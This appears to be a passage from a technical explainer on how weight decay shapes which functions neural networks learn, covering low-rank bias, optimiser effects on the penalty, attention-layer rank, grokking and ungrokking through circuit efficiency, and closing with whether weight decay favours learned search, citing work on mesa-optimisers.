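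where the second factor measures how strongly the output responds to weight i, averaged over the inputs. This is a weighted ℓ1 penalty. A weight that barely affects the output adds little to it, however large the weight is. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change R_lin, so the weights (1, 6) and (√6, √6) from the first example have the same value.

In a deep network, ordinary weight decay penalises the average of the functions (x₁, 0) and (0, x₂) more than either one, but R_lin does not. If each input has a typical size of 1 and passes through its own chain of ten weights, R_lin per layer is 1 for both functions and for their average.

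R_lin also indicates how many connections a network needs. If we delete connections at random and enlarge the remaining ones to compensate, about R_lin²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. A network of any size with R_lin = 10 could therefore shrink to about 10,000 connections for an error of 0.1. This calculation is approximate, so Jacot's proofs use a more complicated measure, R(θ), which also limits how sensitive the output is to each layer.

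Jacot's main result bounds R from both sides. A function with small circuits has networks with small R, and networks with small R can be turned back into small circuits, but converting a circuit to a network and back can square its size. If a circuit with S gates provides a correction of size ε, the corresponding network has R of about εS. Pruning that network to an error of ε leaves about (εS)²/ε² = S² connections. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, minimising R when the best circuit has 1,000 gates might therefore give a circuit with a million. The two bounds also measure error and circuit size slightly differently. Jacot suspects that the square is necessary only for functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps. He obtains a much smaller gap for functions built from smooth parts.

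R also favours smooth functions. A small circuit can output 0 for inputs below a threshold and 1 above it, but a network can only approximate such a jump with a very steep slope, which makes R large.

Minimising R is not the same as applying weight decay, and Jacot doesn't prove that gradient descent minimises either R or circuit size. He reports early signs that convexity removes some obstacles to training, but leaves the analysis of training for later work.

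### Five meanings of "simple"

Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, has many versions, as physicists note in a University of Oxford commentary on why deep networks generalise. The version that applies to a network depends on its architecture and on the penalty:

| What "simple" means | Architecture | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank | Fully connected linear network with more than two layers | Weight decay; wide enough hidden layers; several inputs and outputs |
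| Few or gentle kinks | One hidden layer of ReLUs | Weight decay; any width. A preference for few kinks needs penalised biases, and the proof covers one input and most datasets |
| Few dimensions | Deep fully connected ReLU network | Weight decay; very large depth. The exact limit is known only for some functions |
| Small circuit | Residual network of any size | Weighted ℓ1 penalty instead of weight decay; smooth enough functions with γ above 2; circuit size may be squared |
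| Short program | Looped transformer | Weight decay; constant precision; very complex functions; unlimited running time |

The lowest-rank function that fits the data does not always have the shortest program, even when there is only one training example. Suppose that a list x of 1,000 random signs, each 1 or −1, is both the input and the desired output. One function that fits this example returns any input unchanged. Its program is tiny, but its matrix has rank 1,000. Another function that fits multiplies its input by the rank-one matrix xxᵀ/1000, but its program has to store x, which takes about 1,000 bits.

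In a ten-layer linear network, the smallest squared weight norm is 10,000 for the first function and 10 for the second, so weight decay strongly favours the second, even though its program is longer. Given a new input, the first function returns it unchanged, while the second returns a multiple of the training example.

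## Do trained networks actually end up at low-norm functions?

Training may not find the lowest-norm function that fits the data. Gradient descent can get stuck at a worse function or stop too early. Normalisation layers can make the size of the weights irrelevant to the function, and with popular optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), weight decay is not equivalent to a penalty on squared weights. Experiments show that weight decay lowers the rank of some matrices in real networks, but in language-model pretraining, much of its effect seems to come from changing the size of the training steps.

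### Getting stuck and running out of time

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by four weights in a row and must turn the input 1 into 6. If all four weights start at the same value w and λ = 0.1, training minimises (w⁴ − 6)² + 0.4w². When w is small, changing it barely affects w⁴, so the penalty dominates. From any start below about 0.13, the weights shrink to zero, where the total is 36. From a larger start they reach about 1.56, where the total is 0.98. With only two weights in a row, zero is no longer a local minimum, and training reaches the lowest total from any positive start.

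No known algorithm can always avoid local minima and find the exact minimum in a reasonable time. Godfrey and colleagues cite a proof that finding it is NP-hard for deep linear convolutional networks, even those with a single output.

Weight decay is also slow. If we write the penalty as (λ/2)‖θ‖², each step multiplies the weights by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate. A weight that the loss ignores therefore takes about 1/(αλ) steps to fall to 37% of its starting value. For α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps, and a network may fit its training data long before then. (Grokking, a sudden late rise in test accuracy, may be a result of this slow movement towards lower norm.)

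### A guarantee for deep linear networks

Under some conditions, training provably overcomes both problems. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) study networks that reconstruct signals from too few measurements, such as a signal of 200 numbers from 100 measurements. Recovery is possible because all the signals lie in an unknown subspace with few dimensions. Many networks fit the training examples, but the one with the smallest penalty also ignores any part of a measurement that no signal in the subspace could have produced. It therefore filters out much of the noise in new measurements.

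They prove that gradient descent with weight decay finds a network with nearly this property, starting from ordinary random weights. Training goes through two phases:

1. The error on the training data falls by at least a constant factor per step until it reaches a level that depends on λ.
2. The error stays low, though it may rise a little, while decay removes the network's response to directions outside the training measurements. The loss never changes how the first layer responds to those directions, so decay is the only thing acting on that response.

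The second phase can be much longer than the first. With five layers of width 400, signals spread evenly over their subspace, and an accuracy setting of 0.001, the formulas give about 130 steps for the first phase and 85,000 for the whole run. Doubling the accuracy halves λ and doubles the length of the run.

The theorem requires very wide layers and measurements that roughly preserve signal lengths, and it holds only with high probability. Laus and colleagues contrast it with an earlier result by Wang and Jacot on training with random samples of the data. In that result, training first produces a network whose rank is too high and may later produce a low-rank one, but the low-rank network is not guaranteed to fit the data well.

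For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Laus and colleagues added random noise to the measurements and found that weight decay made a ReLU network's reconstructions considerably more robust. Godfrey and colleagues found that weight decay made stacks of full-size convolutions match the frequencies in the training images more closely, and the same effect appeared in a small standard image classifier.

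They suspect that features of the architecture, such as small filters, cause the networks' unexplained sensitivity to low frequencies missing from the training images. Short training seems a less likely cause, because the sensitivity would then be left over from the random starting weights, and in many cases it was lower at the start than after training. The preference also depended on the loss. Networks trained with a contrastive loss, which spreads the outputs for different images apart, no longer followed the predicted pattern.

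### Normalisation layers

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, gives each neuron's output a fixed average and spread over the current batch of examples. If we double all the weights just before such a layer, the layer undoes the change. Weight decay can therefore shrink those weights almost to zero without changing the function. This means they add nothing to any function's representation cost, and penalising them does not favour one function over another.

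Shrinking these weights still affects training, because it makes each step larger relative to them. If the weights are ten times smaller, the same small change rotates them ten times as far, so the gradient is ten times larger. A step of gradient descent is then 100 times larger relative to the weights. Researchers call this relative step size the effective learning rate. For plain gradient descent it is α/‖w‖², where α is the learning rate and w is the vector of weights before the normalisation layer.

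Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, tested whether the effective learning rate explains the benefits of weight decay in three image classifiers that use batch normalisation in almost all their layers. Decay during the first 50 epochs alone worked about as well as decay throughout, while decay starting after epoch 50 helped little. They also trained the same networks without decay, but rescaled the weights after each epoch to match the norm from a run with decay. This roughly reproduced the accuracy of every schedule, so decay probably helped these networks mainly by changing the effective learning rate.

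### How Adam changes the penalty

Adam, long the standard optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v). It changes the weight by −α·m/√v, which makes the step roughly the same size whether gradients are large or small. If we add the L2 penalty to the loss, its gradient λw enters both averages, and Adam divides the decay by √v too.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ is 0.01, and their gradients have typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. At each step, Adam with an L2 penalty decays the first weight by about 0.001α and the second by about 0.1α. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which keeps the penalty out of the averages and subtracts αλw directly, so each weight here decays by 0.01α.

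AdamW's decoupled decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, but it isn't equivalent to penalizing squared weights. Suppose the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example, with input (1, 3) and output 5. The fit with the smallest sum of squares is w = (0.5, 1.5). The gradient of w₂ is always three times that of w₁, but AdamW divides by √v, which removes this factor, so the gradient step changes both weights by the same amount. Decay multiplies the difference between them by 1 − αλ at every step, so the weights end up nearly equal, at about (1.25, 1.25).

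This solution has a larger sum of squares than the other (3.125 against 2.5), but its largest weight is smaller (1.25 against 1.5). The two functions also make different predictions. For the input (1, 0), this solution gives 1.25 and the other gives 0.5.

The difference may matter less in practice than it does here. Bjorck and colleagues compared the two kinds of decay on language tasks and reinforcement learning and found that decoupling made tuning easier but didn't improve the best performance.

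### Limits instead of prices

Decoupled decay also limits the size of each weight. Adam's steps average at most about α, while decay shrinks the weight by αλ|w| per step. Once |w| reaches 1/λ, decay is large enough to cancel even Adam's largest average step.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, study training that uses the whole dataset at every step. They prove that if AdamW converges, then under mild conditions on its settings, every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient, and no small change within those limits would lower the loss to first order. The theorem doesn't determine which of the permitted solutions AdamW reaches. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, so both (0.5, 1.5) and (1.25, 1.25) satisfy it.

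Xie and Li tested the limit on a small two-layer transformer, using λ = 1 and λ = 2. With three settings for Adam's running averages, the largest weight settled below the predicted limits of 1 and 0.5. With Adam's default setting it didn't, but their proof doesn't cover that case. It applies only when the running averages for m and v are similar or the decay is very weak. They also expect noisy gradients to keep weights from reaching the limit, because noise makes √v larger relative to m.

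Muon, a newer optimiser, averages each weight matrix's gradient over recent steps, then keeps the average's singular directions and sets its nonzero singular values to 1. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that decoupled decay then limits the weight matrix's spectral norm (its largest singular value) to 1/λ. If the norm starts above this limit, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − αλ. Once within the limit, the norm stays there.

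Sfyraki and Wang obtained a similar result using a different method, summarised in *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026). Each step moves the weight matrix part of the way towards the permitted matrix that would reduce the loss most, as estimated from the current gradient. This is the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to minimise a function within limits.

A limit on the largest singular value doesn't favour low rank. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, and a matrix with a hundred singular values of 10 satisfies it just as well as a matrix with one. But without decay, the spectral norms of the matrices that Muon produces drift upwards during training. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) traces this drift to growth in the lengths of the matrices' rows.

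### Low rank in attention layers

Attention layers in transformers provide a direct test of whether weight decay lowers rank in real networks. An attention layer uses the product of a query matrix and a key matrix to determine how much one position in a text draws on another, and the product of a value matrix and a projection matrix to determine what information it copies. Only these products affect the layer's output, so each pair works like a two-layer linear network, for which weight decay amounts to a penalty on the nuclear norm of the product, the sum of its singular values.

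*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that this correspondence holds at every local minimum of the loss plus decay, not only at the global minimum. At each one, the two matrices are balanced, and their product is a local minimum of the loss plus the nuclear norm (among matrices whose rank the pair can reach). The gap between the two penalties also shrinks exponentially during training, provided the weights stay bounded, so decay can push towards low rank long before the loss has settled.

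Suppose a two-layer linear network, with suitably standardised inputs, has to learn a matrix with singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With λ = 0.4, weight decay subtracts 0.4 from each value, stopping at zero. The two smallest become zero and the others become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the rank falls from five to three. If the network were a single weight matrix, decay would instead divide all five values by 1.4, and the rank would stay at five.

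Kobayashi and colleagues report that weight decay significantly lowered the rank of both products in language and vision models, and they found signs of the same effect in the published weights of Llama 2. But low rank could make language models worse, and setting the decay for attention layers separately from the rest had advantages.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the measurement on larger models and found a weaker effect. More decay still reduced the rank, but at the usual λ = 0.1 the query-key and value-projection products were both close to full rank. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product in a model with a billion weights, while the value-projection product stayed close to full rank.

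### Is decay just a different learning rate?

Language models often see each piece of training text about once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it, yet weight decay still helps. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the effective learning rate explains this. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 50,000 steps, using λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Both runs with decay ended with a lower training loss than the run without it. The gap between training and validation loss was close to zero even without decay, so the benefit didn't come from preventing overfitting.

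They then trained the model without decay, adjusting the learning rate at every step so that α/‖w‖, the effective learning rate for Adam-like optimisers, matched that of a run with decay. This reproduced the whole loss curve of the run with decay, but only with 32-bit numbers. In the less precise 16-bit format that developers commonly use, the matched runs diverged, so decay also helped keep training stable.

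The run was also short relative to the time weights take to decay. With λ = 0.1 and their learning-rate schedule, a weight that had no effect on the loss would still have had about a fifth of its starting value at the end.

Experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues on image classifiers show more directly that weight norm doesn't determine which function training finds. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to the same small value. Several runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. The runs with large initial learning rates had the lowest test errors. The researchers conjecture that decay sustains the random noise in training, and that this noise favours networks whose outputs change little when their weights change.

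The language-model result has a narrower scope. Matching loss curves show that two runs predict text equally well on average, not that they learn the same function. Han and colleagues give a reason to care about the difference. They pretrained models from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families with various amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a specific task. The best amount of decay depended on when they measured performance:

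| Model | Tokens of text per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 made the pretraining loss slightly worse (from 2.609 to 2.621), but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Decay had therefore changed something that the pretraining loss didn't measure. Some models with similar pretraining losses also performed differently after fine-tuning.

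Simple classifiers also predicted a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the internal activations of models trained with stronger weight decay, and these models had a smaller gap between training and validation loss. Han and colleagues suggest that these changes, along with lower attention rank, may explain why the models adapted better, but they don't show that any of these changes caused the improvement.

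The effective learning rate might still explain part of the advantage of stronger decay. The advantage persisted when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in pretraining, but that is a weaker test than matching the effective rate at every step.

Decay may matter more when text is scarce and the model is trained on it repeatedly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and others, 2025), cited by Han and colleagues, found that stronger decay improves the pretraining loss in this setting. Repetition gives a model more opportunity to memorise its data, so decay's preference among the functions that fit the data could have more influence than in a single pass.

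### When every norm grows

Training is biased towards some solutions even without weight decay, and this bias may not be towards a low norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, prove that for some matrices with missing entries, training a linear network to fill them in drives every norm of the completed matrix towards infinity. They suggest that training is better understood as minimising rank.

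A 2×2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is unknown, shows how this can happen. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so the product of its two singular values is always 1. Both are 1 at x = 0, but at x = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is almost rank one relative to its norm.

Suppose a deep linear network starts with balanced layers and a positive determinant. Gradient flow never changes the determinant's sign, so the product of the two diagonal entries stays greater than the product of the two off-diagonal entries. To fit the data, the off-diagonal entries must approach 1 while the lower-right entry approaches 0, so the upper-left entry, x, must grow without limit.

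Razin and Cohen's theorem covers quasi-norms as well as norms, including the Schatten quasi-norms that describe deep linear networks. This matters because the representation cost of a deep network isn't strictly a norm, since Ongie and Parhi's analysis shows that its unit ball need not be convex. However, the theorem concerns training without an explicit penalty, so it doesn't change which function weight decay prefers. In the example, the penalty is smallest at x = 0 for every depth above one, because two singular values whose product is 1 have the smallest penalty when they are equal. Weight decay therefore prefers the solution furthest from rank one.

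Even with weight decay, training may not reach x = 0. The penalty stops x from growing forever, but the determinant still can't change sign. With four layers, squared error and a penalty of 0.001‖θ‖², training can settle near x = 16, where the loss plus penalty is about 0.020, compared with about 0.008 at x = 0.

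## Does weight decay favour a general rule over memorised answers?

Weight decay can keep changing a network's function long after the network fits its training data. If the network has memorised the data, this sometimes replaces the memorised answers with a general rule. Decay pushes towards the rule only if the rule has a smaller weight norm than memorisation, which usually requires enough training examples. With too few examples, decay can push a network that has already learned the rule back into memorising.

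### Grokking on modular addition

Researchers usually study this change on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37. They train a network on some of the 113², or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. A network that only memorised its training pairs would do no better on the others than guessing, which is right about once in 113 tries.

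Power and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks often memorise first and learn to add much later, a delayed improvement they called grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a run in which a small transformer answered every training example correctly by step 200. Its loss on the test examples began to fall only at about step 3,500, and it did well on them by step 6,000. The weight norm was highest at about step 200 and then fell.

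Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the rule such networks learn. The network represents each number as a rotation, so that 5, for example, becomes 5/113 of a full turn. It combines the two rotations and gives the highest score to the number whose rotation matches the result. A full turn leads back to the start, as on a clock, so the rule works for every pair, including pairs that were not in the training data.

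### Circuit efficiency

A classifier gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and chooses the highest. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how far the correct answer's logit is ahead of the others. The loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at 10, but never reaches zero. So even after the classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent keeps increasing the margins, usually by enlarging the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and eventually the two effects balance.

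Varma and colleagues consider a network with two internal mechanisms, or circuits (unrelated to logic-gate circuits), that both answer the training examples correctly, one by recalling memorised answers and the other by computing the rule. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. Once the network fits the data, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the weight-decay penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. If the rule-computing circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly, the network memorises first and generalises later.

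They checked this reasoning in a simulation, using two fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths in place of the circuits. When the general table was more efficient than the memorising table but slower to develop, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both developed at the same speed, the test loss fell without a delay. The simulation shows that greater efficiency and slower development of the general solution are sufficient for grokking, but real networks might not meet these conditions.

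### A rule against a table

Memorising needs more weight norm as the dataset grows, because each new example is another answer to store. Varma and colleagues argue that an extra example can never reduce the norm needed to fit a dataset, since any network that fits the larger dataset also fits the smaller one. The network needs additional or larger weights unless it already predicts the new example correctly.

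As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that, for outputs of a given size, a rule needs 100 units of squared weight norm and a table of memorised answers needs 2 units per example. The table has the smaller norm below 50 examples, and the rule does above 50.

A network can also combine the two, with each supplying part of the output. In the simulation, multiplying a circuit's strength by s multiplies its squared norm by s^(2/κ), where κ plays the role of depth. For κ of 2 or more, the cheapest network uses only the cheaper circuit. For smaller κ, it uses a mixture:

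| Training examples | Cost of the table | Cost of the rule | Rule's share of the output, κ = 1.2 | Rule's share, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 8% | 0% |
| 25 | 50 | 100 | 26% | 0% |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 74% | 100% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 100 | 97% | 100% |

The critical dataset size is the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, here 50. Doubling the decay coefficient doubles the penalty on both the rule and the table, so the critical size stays at 50. Stronger decay may speed up the change from one to the other, but it doesn't change which one has the smaller penalty.

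Some tasks have too few possible inputs to reach the critical size. If the toy case had only 30 different questions, the table would always have a smaller weight decay penalty than the rule.

### Testing the predictions

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on large datasets and kept those whose outputs came almost entirely from the rotation rule. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size. The random starting weights also affected efficiency, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

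The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they added perfectly, then continued training on a subset of the same pairs. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. Networks often forget an old task while learning a new one, but here the task stayed the same and the researchers only removed examples.

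Test accuracy dropped sharply as the subsets got smaller, and the curves for different strengths of decay almost coincided, as predicted. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and in most of them the strength of decay again didn't affect the dataset size at which accuracy dropped.

Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and moderate test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it. They trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least 6 showed clear semi-grokking at the end. Their main example finished at 83% test accuracy. Another network, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed near 55% for about 10 million epochs before reaching 100%, just as its weight norm suddenly dropped. They suspect training had found a more efficient version of the rule.

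The critical dataset size also depends on where training starts. Some networks with random starting weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the general rule kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept of a critical dataset size oversimplified. On small datasets, the networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss, so the others had not reached the minimum.

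### Moving along the perfect fits

Circuit efficiency compares two solutions but doesn't describe how the weights move between them. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the path with the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1) and within ten steps reach about (0, 2), which fits the example. Over the next few hundred steps they move to about (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly.

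The loss changes both weights by the same amount, so only decay can reduce the difference between them. Any weights that add up to 2 fit the example, and (1, 1) has the smallest squared norm among them (2, compared with 4 for (0, 2)). But if the intended rule were "double the second number", (0, 2) would be correct, and decay would wrongly replace it with (1, 1).

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training has the same two stages in much more general models, in the limit of very weak decay:

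1. The weights follow the path they would take without decay, until the loss stops changing them.
2. After a time of about 1/λ, where λ is the decay coefficient, they move slowly through the connected set of weights with equally low loss, always in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

Musat proves a similar result for squared error and smooth networks. Near the set of weights that fit the data perfectly, the gradient of the loss points almost straight towards or away from the set. The loss therefore keeps the weights near the set, and only weight decay moves them along it. In small networks trained on modular addition, he found that the weights followed the norm-reducing direction most closely during grokking.

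Boursier and colleagues also trained a two-layer linear network to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with about half its entries missing. The network soon fitted the known entries but predicted the missing ones badly. Much later, all but three of the singular values shrank towards zero, and the network recovered the true matrix.

Their theorem doesn't cover classifiers that can separate the training data perfectly, because without decay the weights of such a classifier grow forever. That excludes modular addition with cross-entropy, the setting Varma and colleagues studied. The second stage can also end at a local minimum of the norm.

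The theorem also doesn't imply that test performance improves. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. It describes grokking as a transition from a misspecified to a well-specified prior, meaning that training first favours solutions by a criterion that doesn't suit the task, such as closeness to the starting weights, and later favours a low norm, which suits the task.

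### Two training clocks

Tan and colleagues study classification with deep linear networks, where weight decay acts as a Schatten penalty on the product of the layers. They compare how long the network takes to fit the labels with how long its matrix takes to reach a simpler form.

They assume that, after some point, the margins grow at a steady rate. The loss then falls exponentially, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes as long as reducing it from 1 to 0.01. For the second clock, they assume that the sum of the loss and the penalty is very flat near its minimum. Progress then slows as the network approaches the minimum. In one case the theorem covers, getting 100 times closer takes 10 times as long.

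Taken literally, the two assumptions can't both hold forever. Margins can keep growing only if the weights do, but under the second assumption the matrix settles at a finite limit. The assumptions could hold one after the other, if the network first fits the data quickly and then simplifies slowly, but the theorem doesn't prove that training goes through these stages.

For ReLU networks, the result also requires every neuron to stay either on or off for each training example. Tan and colleagues trained ReLU networks on modular addition with λ between 0.6 and 1.0 and found that the networks' effective rank fell late in training. They treat this only as qualitative support.

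### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can also grok without weight decay, although grokking then usually takes longer and is harder to produce. Varma and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They speculate that gradient descent itself favours the general circuit, and that weight decay adds to this bias.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. They argue that training is "lazy" at first. The weights barely move, so the hidden neurons compute nearly the same features as at the random start, and the network fits the data as well as it can with those features. In the later "rich" stage, the features adapt to the task and the network generalises.

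Their main example is a regression task in which the correct output depends only on the square of the input's component along one unknown direction. Ignoring constant factors, a network with fixed features needs D² examples to learn this when the input has D dimensions, while a network that adapts its features needs D. With 100 dimensions, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100. Between these two amounts, a network can fit the training data before it finds the direction.

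Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer and the delay grows. A small constant removes the delay. Adjusting this constant also removed grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, regression can't grok without weight decay, but this task is a counterexample. The result doesn't contradict their theorem, because a delay can also occur in the first stage, before decay matters. They also suggest that the two explanations could be combined if decay triggers or speeds up the change from lazy to rich training. Large weights make training lazier, so shrinking them could have this effect.

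### Rounding errors

Numerical errors explain part of the apparent need for decay. When a computer uses 32-bit numbers, adding anything smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) shows that without decay, the margins can grow until the computed loss is exactly zero. The correct answer's logit then receives no gradient, and learning can stop before the network finds the general rule.

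Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113 then grokked without weight decay, whereas with the usual loss their test accuracy had stayed at chance. The weight norm rose substantially during grokking, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm either. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only enlarges the logits, and the networks generalised without the long delay.

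In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) keep the usual loss but calculate it more accurately. On the task a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy with the standard calculation reached 61%, then fell to 23% when the margins hit the rounding limit. With the corrected calculation, it reached 85%. On addition modulo 31 with decay, the correction raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100% and made the networks grok sooner. It also removed the sudden jumps in training loss that some researchers had proposed as a cause of grokking.

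Rounding probably doesn't explain the results of Varma and colleagues, because they calculated the loss with 64-bit numbers. Barron and colleagues put the rounding limit at a margin of about 37 for 64-bit numbers and about 17 for 32-bit ones. They find that, with decay and Adam's default settings, margins stop growing at about 18.

Varma and colleagues also used AdamW, whose decay is not generally equivalent to a penalty on squared weights. But Barron and colleagues' analysis suggests that the difference matters less at the end of training. Adam adds a small constant ε to the number it divides each gradient by. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, AdamW settles where plain gradient descent would with an L2 penalty of strength ελ. This penalty is tiny for ε = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 1, but so is the loss by that point.

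### What ungrokking adds

Kumar, Prieto and their colleagues show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm, so a late rise in test accuracy isn't evidence that decay caused it. Ungrokking is better evidence for circuit efficiency. Networks that ungrok start with the rule and with features that already suit the task, so slow feature learning can't explain why they return to memorising. Rounding errors could stop a network from learning, but they don't obviously explain why the outcome depends so sharply on dataset size.

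Circuit efficiency therefore remains a good explanation of what weight decay does when it is used, at least for small arithmetic tasks. But it doesn't imply that decay always favours general rules. In ungrokking, a network that already uses the general rule returns to memorising.

### How many examples are enough?

The critical dataset size depends on the task and the architecture, and it can be much larger than the number of examples needed to identify the rule. Parity in a network with one hidden layer is an extreme case. With 100 input variables, a learner that considers only parities could identify the rule from about 100 examples. The bounds of Ardeshir and colleagues imply that, ignoring constant factors, weight decay may need between 10,000 and a million examples to favour the same rule. More examples may not always be enough. In the recurrent networks of Lan and colleagues, an L2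 penalty kept the correct network from being an optimum.

Large models are harder to analyse because they contain many mechanisms that each handle part of a task, such as spelling, grammar or arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect these mechanisms to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning. They argue that grokking is sudden because modular addition has only two groups of solutions with nothing in between, so weight decay in a language model might instead cause many gradual changes.

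Varma and colleagues point to a possible example outside arithmetic. Singh and colleagues found that transformers can first learn to answer from examples in the prompt and later switch to answers stored in their weights. The ability to use the prompt faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Varma and colleagues suggest that using the prompt is the more general mechanism and, with enough data, the more efficient one, meaning that it produces larger outputs for the same weight norm. They didn't measure its efficiency. By the same reasoning, weight decay would favour other general solutions, such as learned search, if they were more efficient than memorising.

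## Does weight decay favour general-purpose search over a set of heuristics?

A network can handle situations it hasn't memorised in at least two ways. It can run a search, scoring several options against a goal and choosing the best, or it can apply heuristics, which are local rules such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". Weight decay favours search only if search needs a smaller weight norm than heuristics that do equally well in training. That depends largely on whether the network can reuse the same weights for each step of the search.

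### The argument that search is compact

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. It calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it does not search through options.

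They expect search to be most useful in varied environments. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but in chess most positions are new, and a search can work out a move for each one as it comes up. Their toy model measures effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate strategies. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation takes f(x) bits of training effort, and the rest goes into heuristics, spread over all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

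(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = 10x. Putting all of P into heuristics gives each of the N kinds of situation 100/N bits, while putting it all into search gives each one 10 bits. Heuristics therefore do better with 5 kinds of situation (20 bits against 10), and search does better with 100 (10 bits against 1). The model is based on training effort rather than weight norm, so it doesn't include weight decay. It also assumes that no heuristic helps in more than one kind of situation, which makes heuristics look worse than they often are.

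Weight decay might favour general-purpose search because a search program can be shorter than a list of specific moves. Suppose the route through a maze passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each. Listing the turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze takes only a few lines of code. With 20 junctions, the list would be shorter. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve every maze even though it was trained on only one. They name penalties on the weights as one possible source of this preference for short descriptions.

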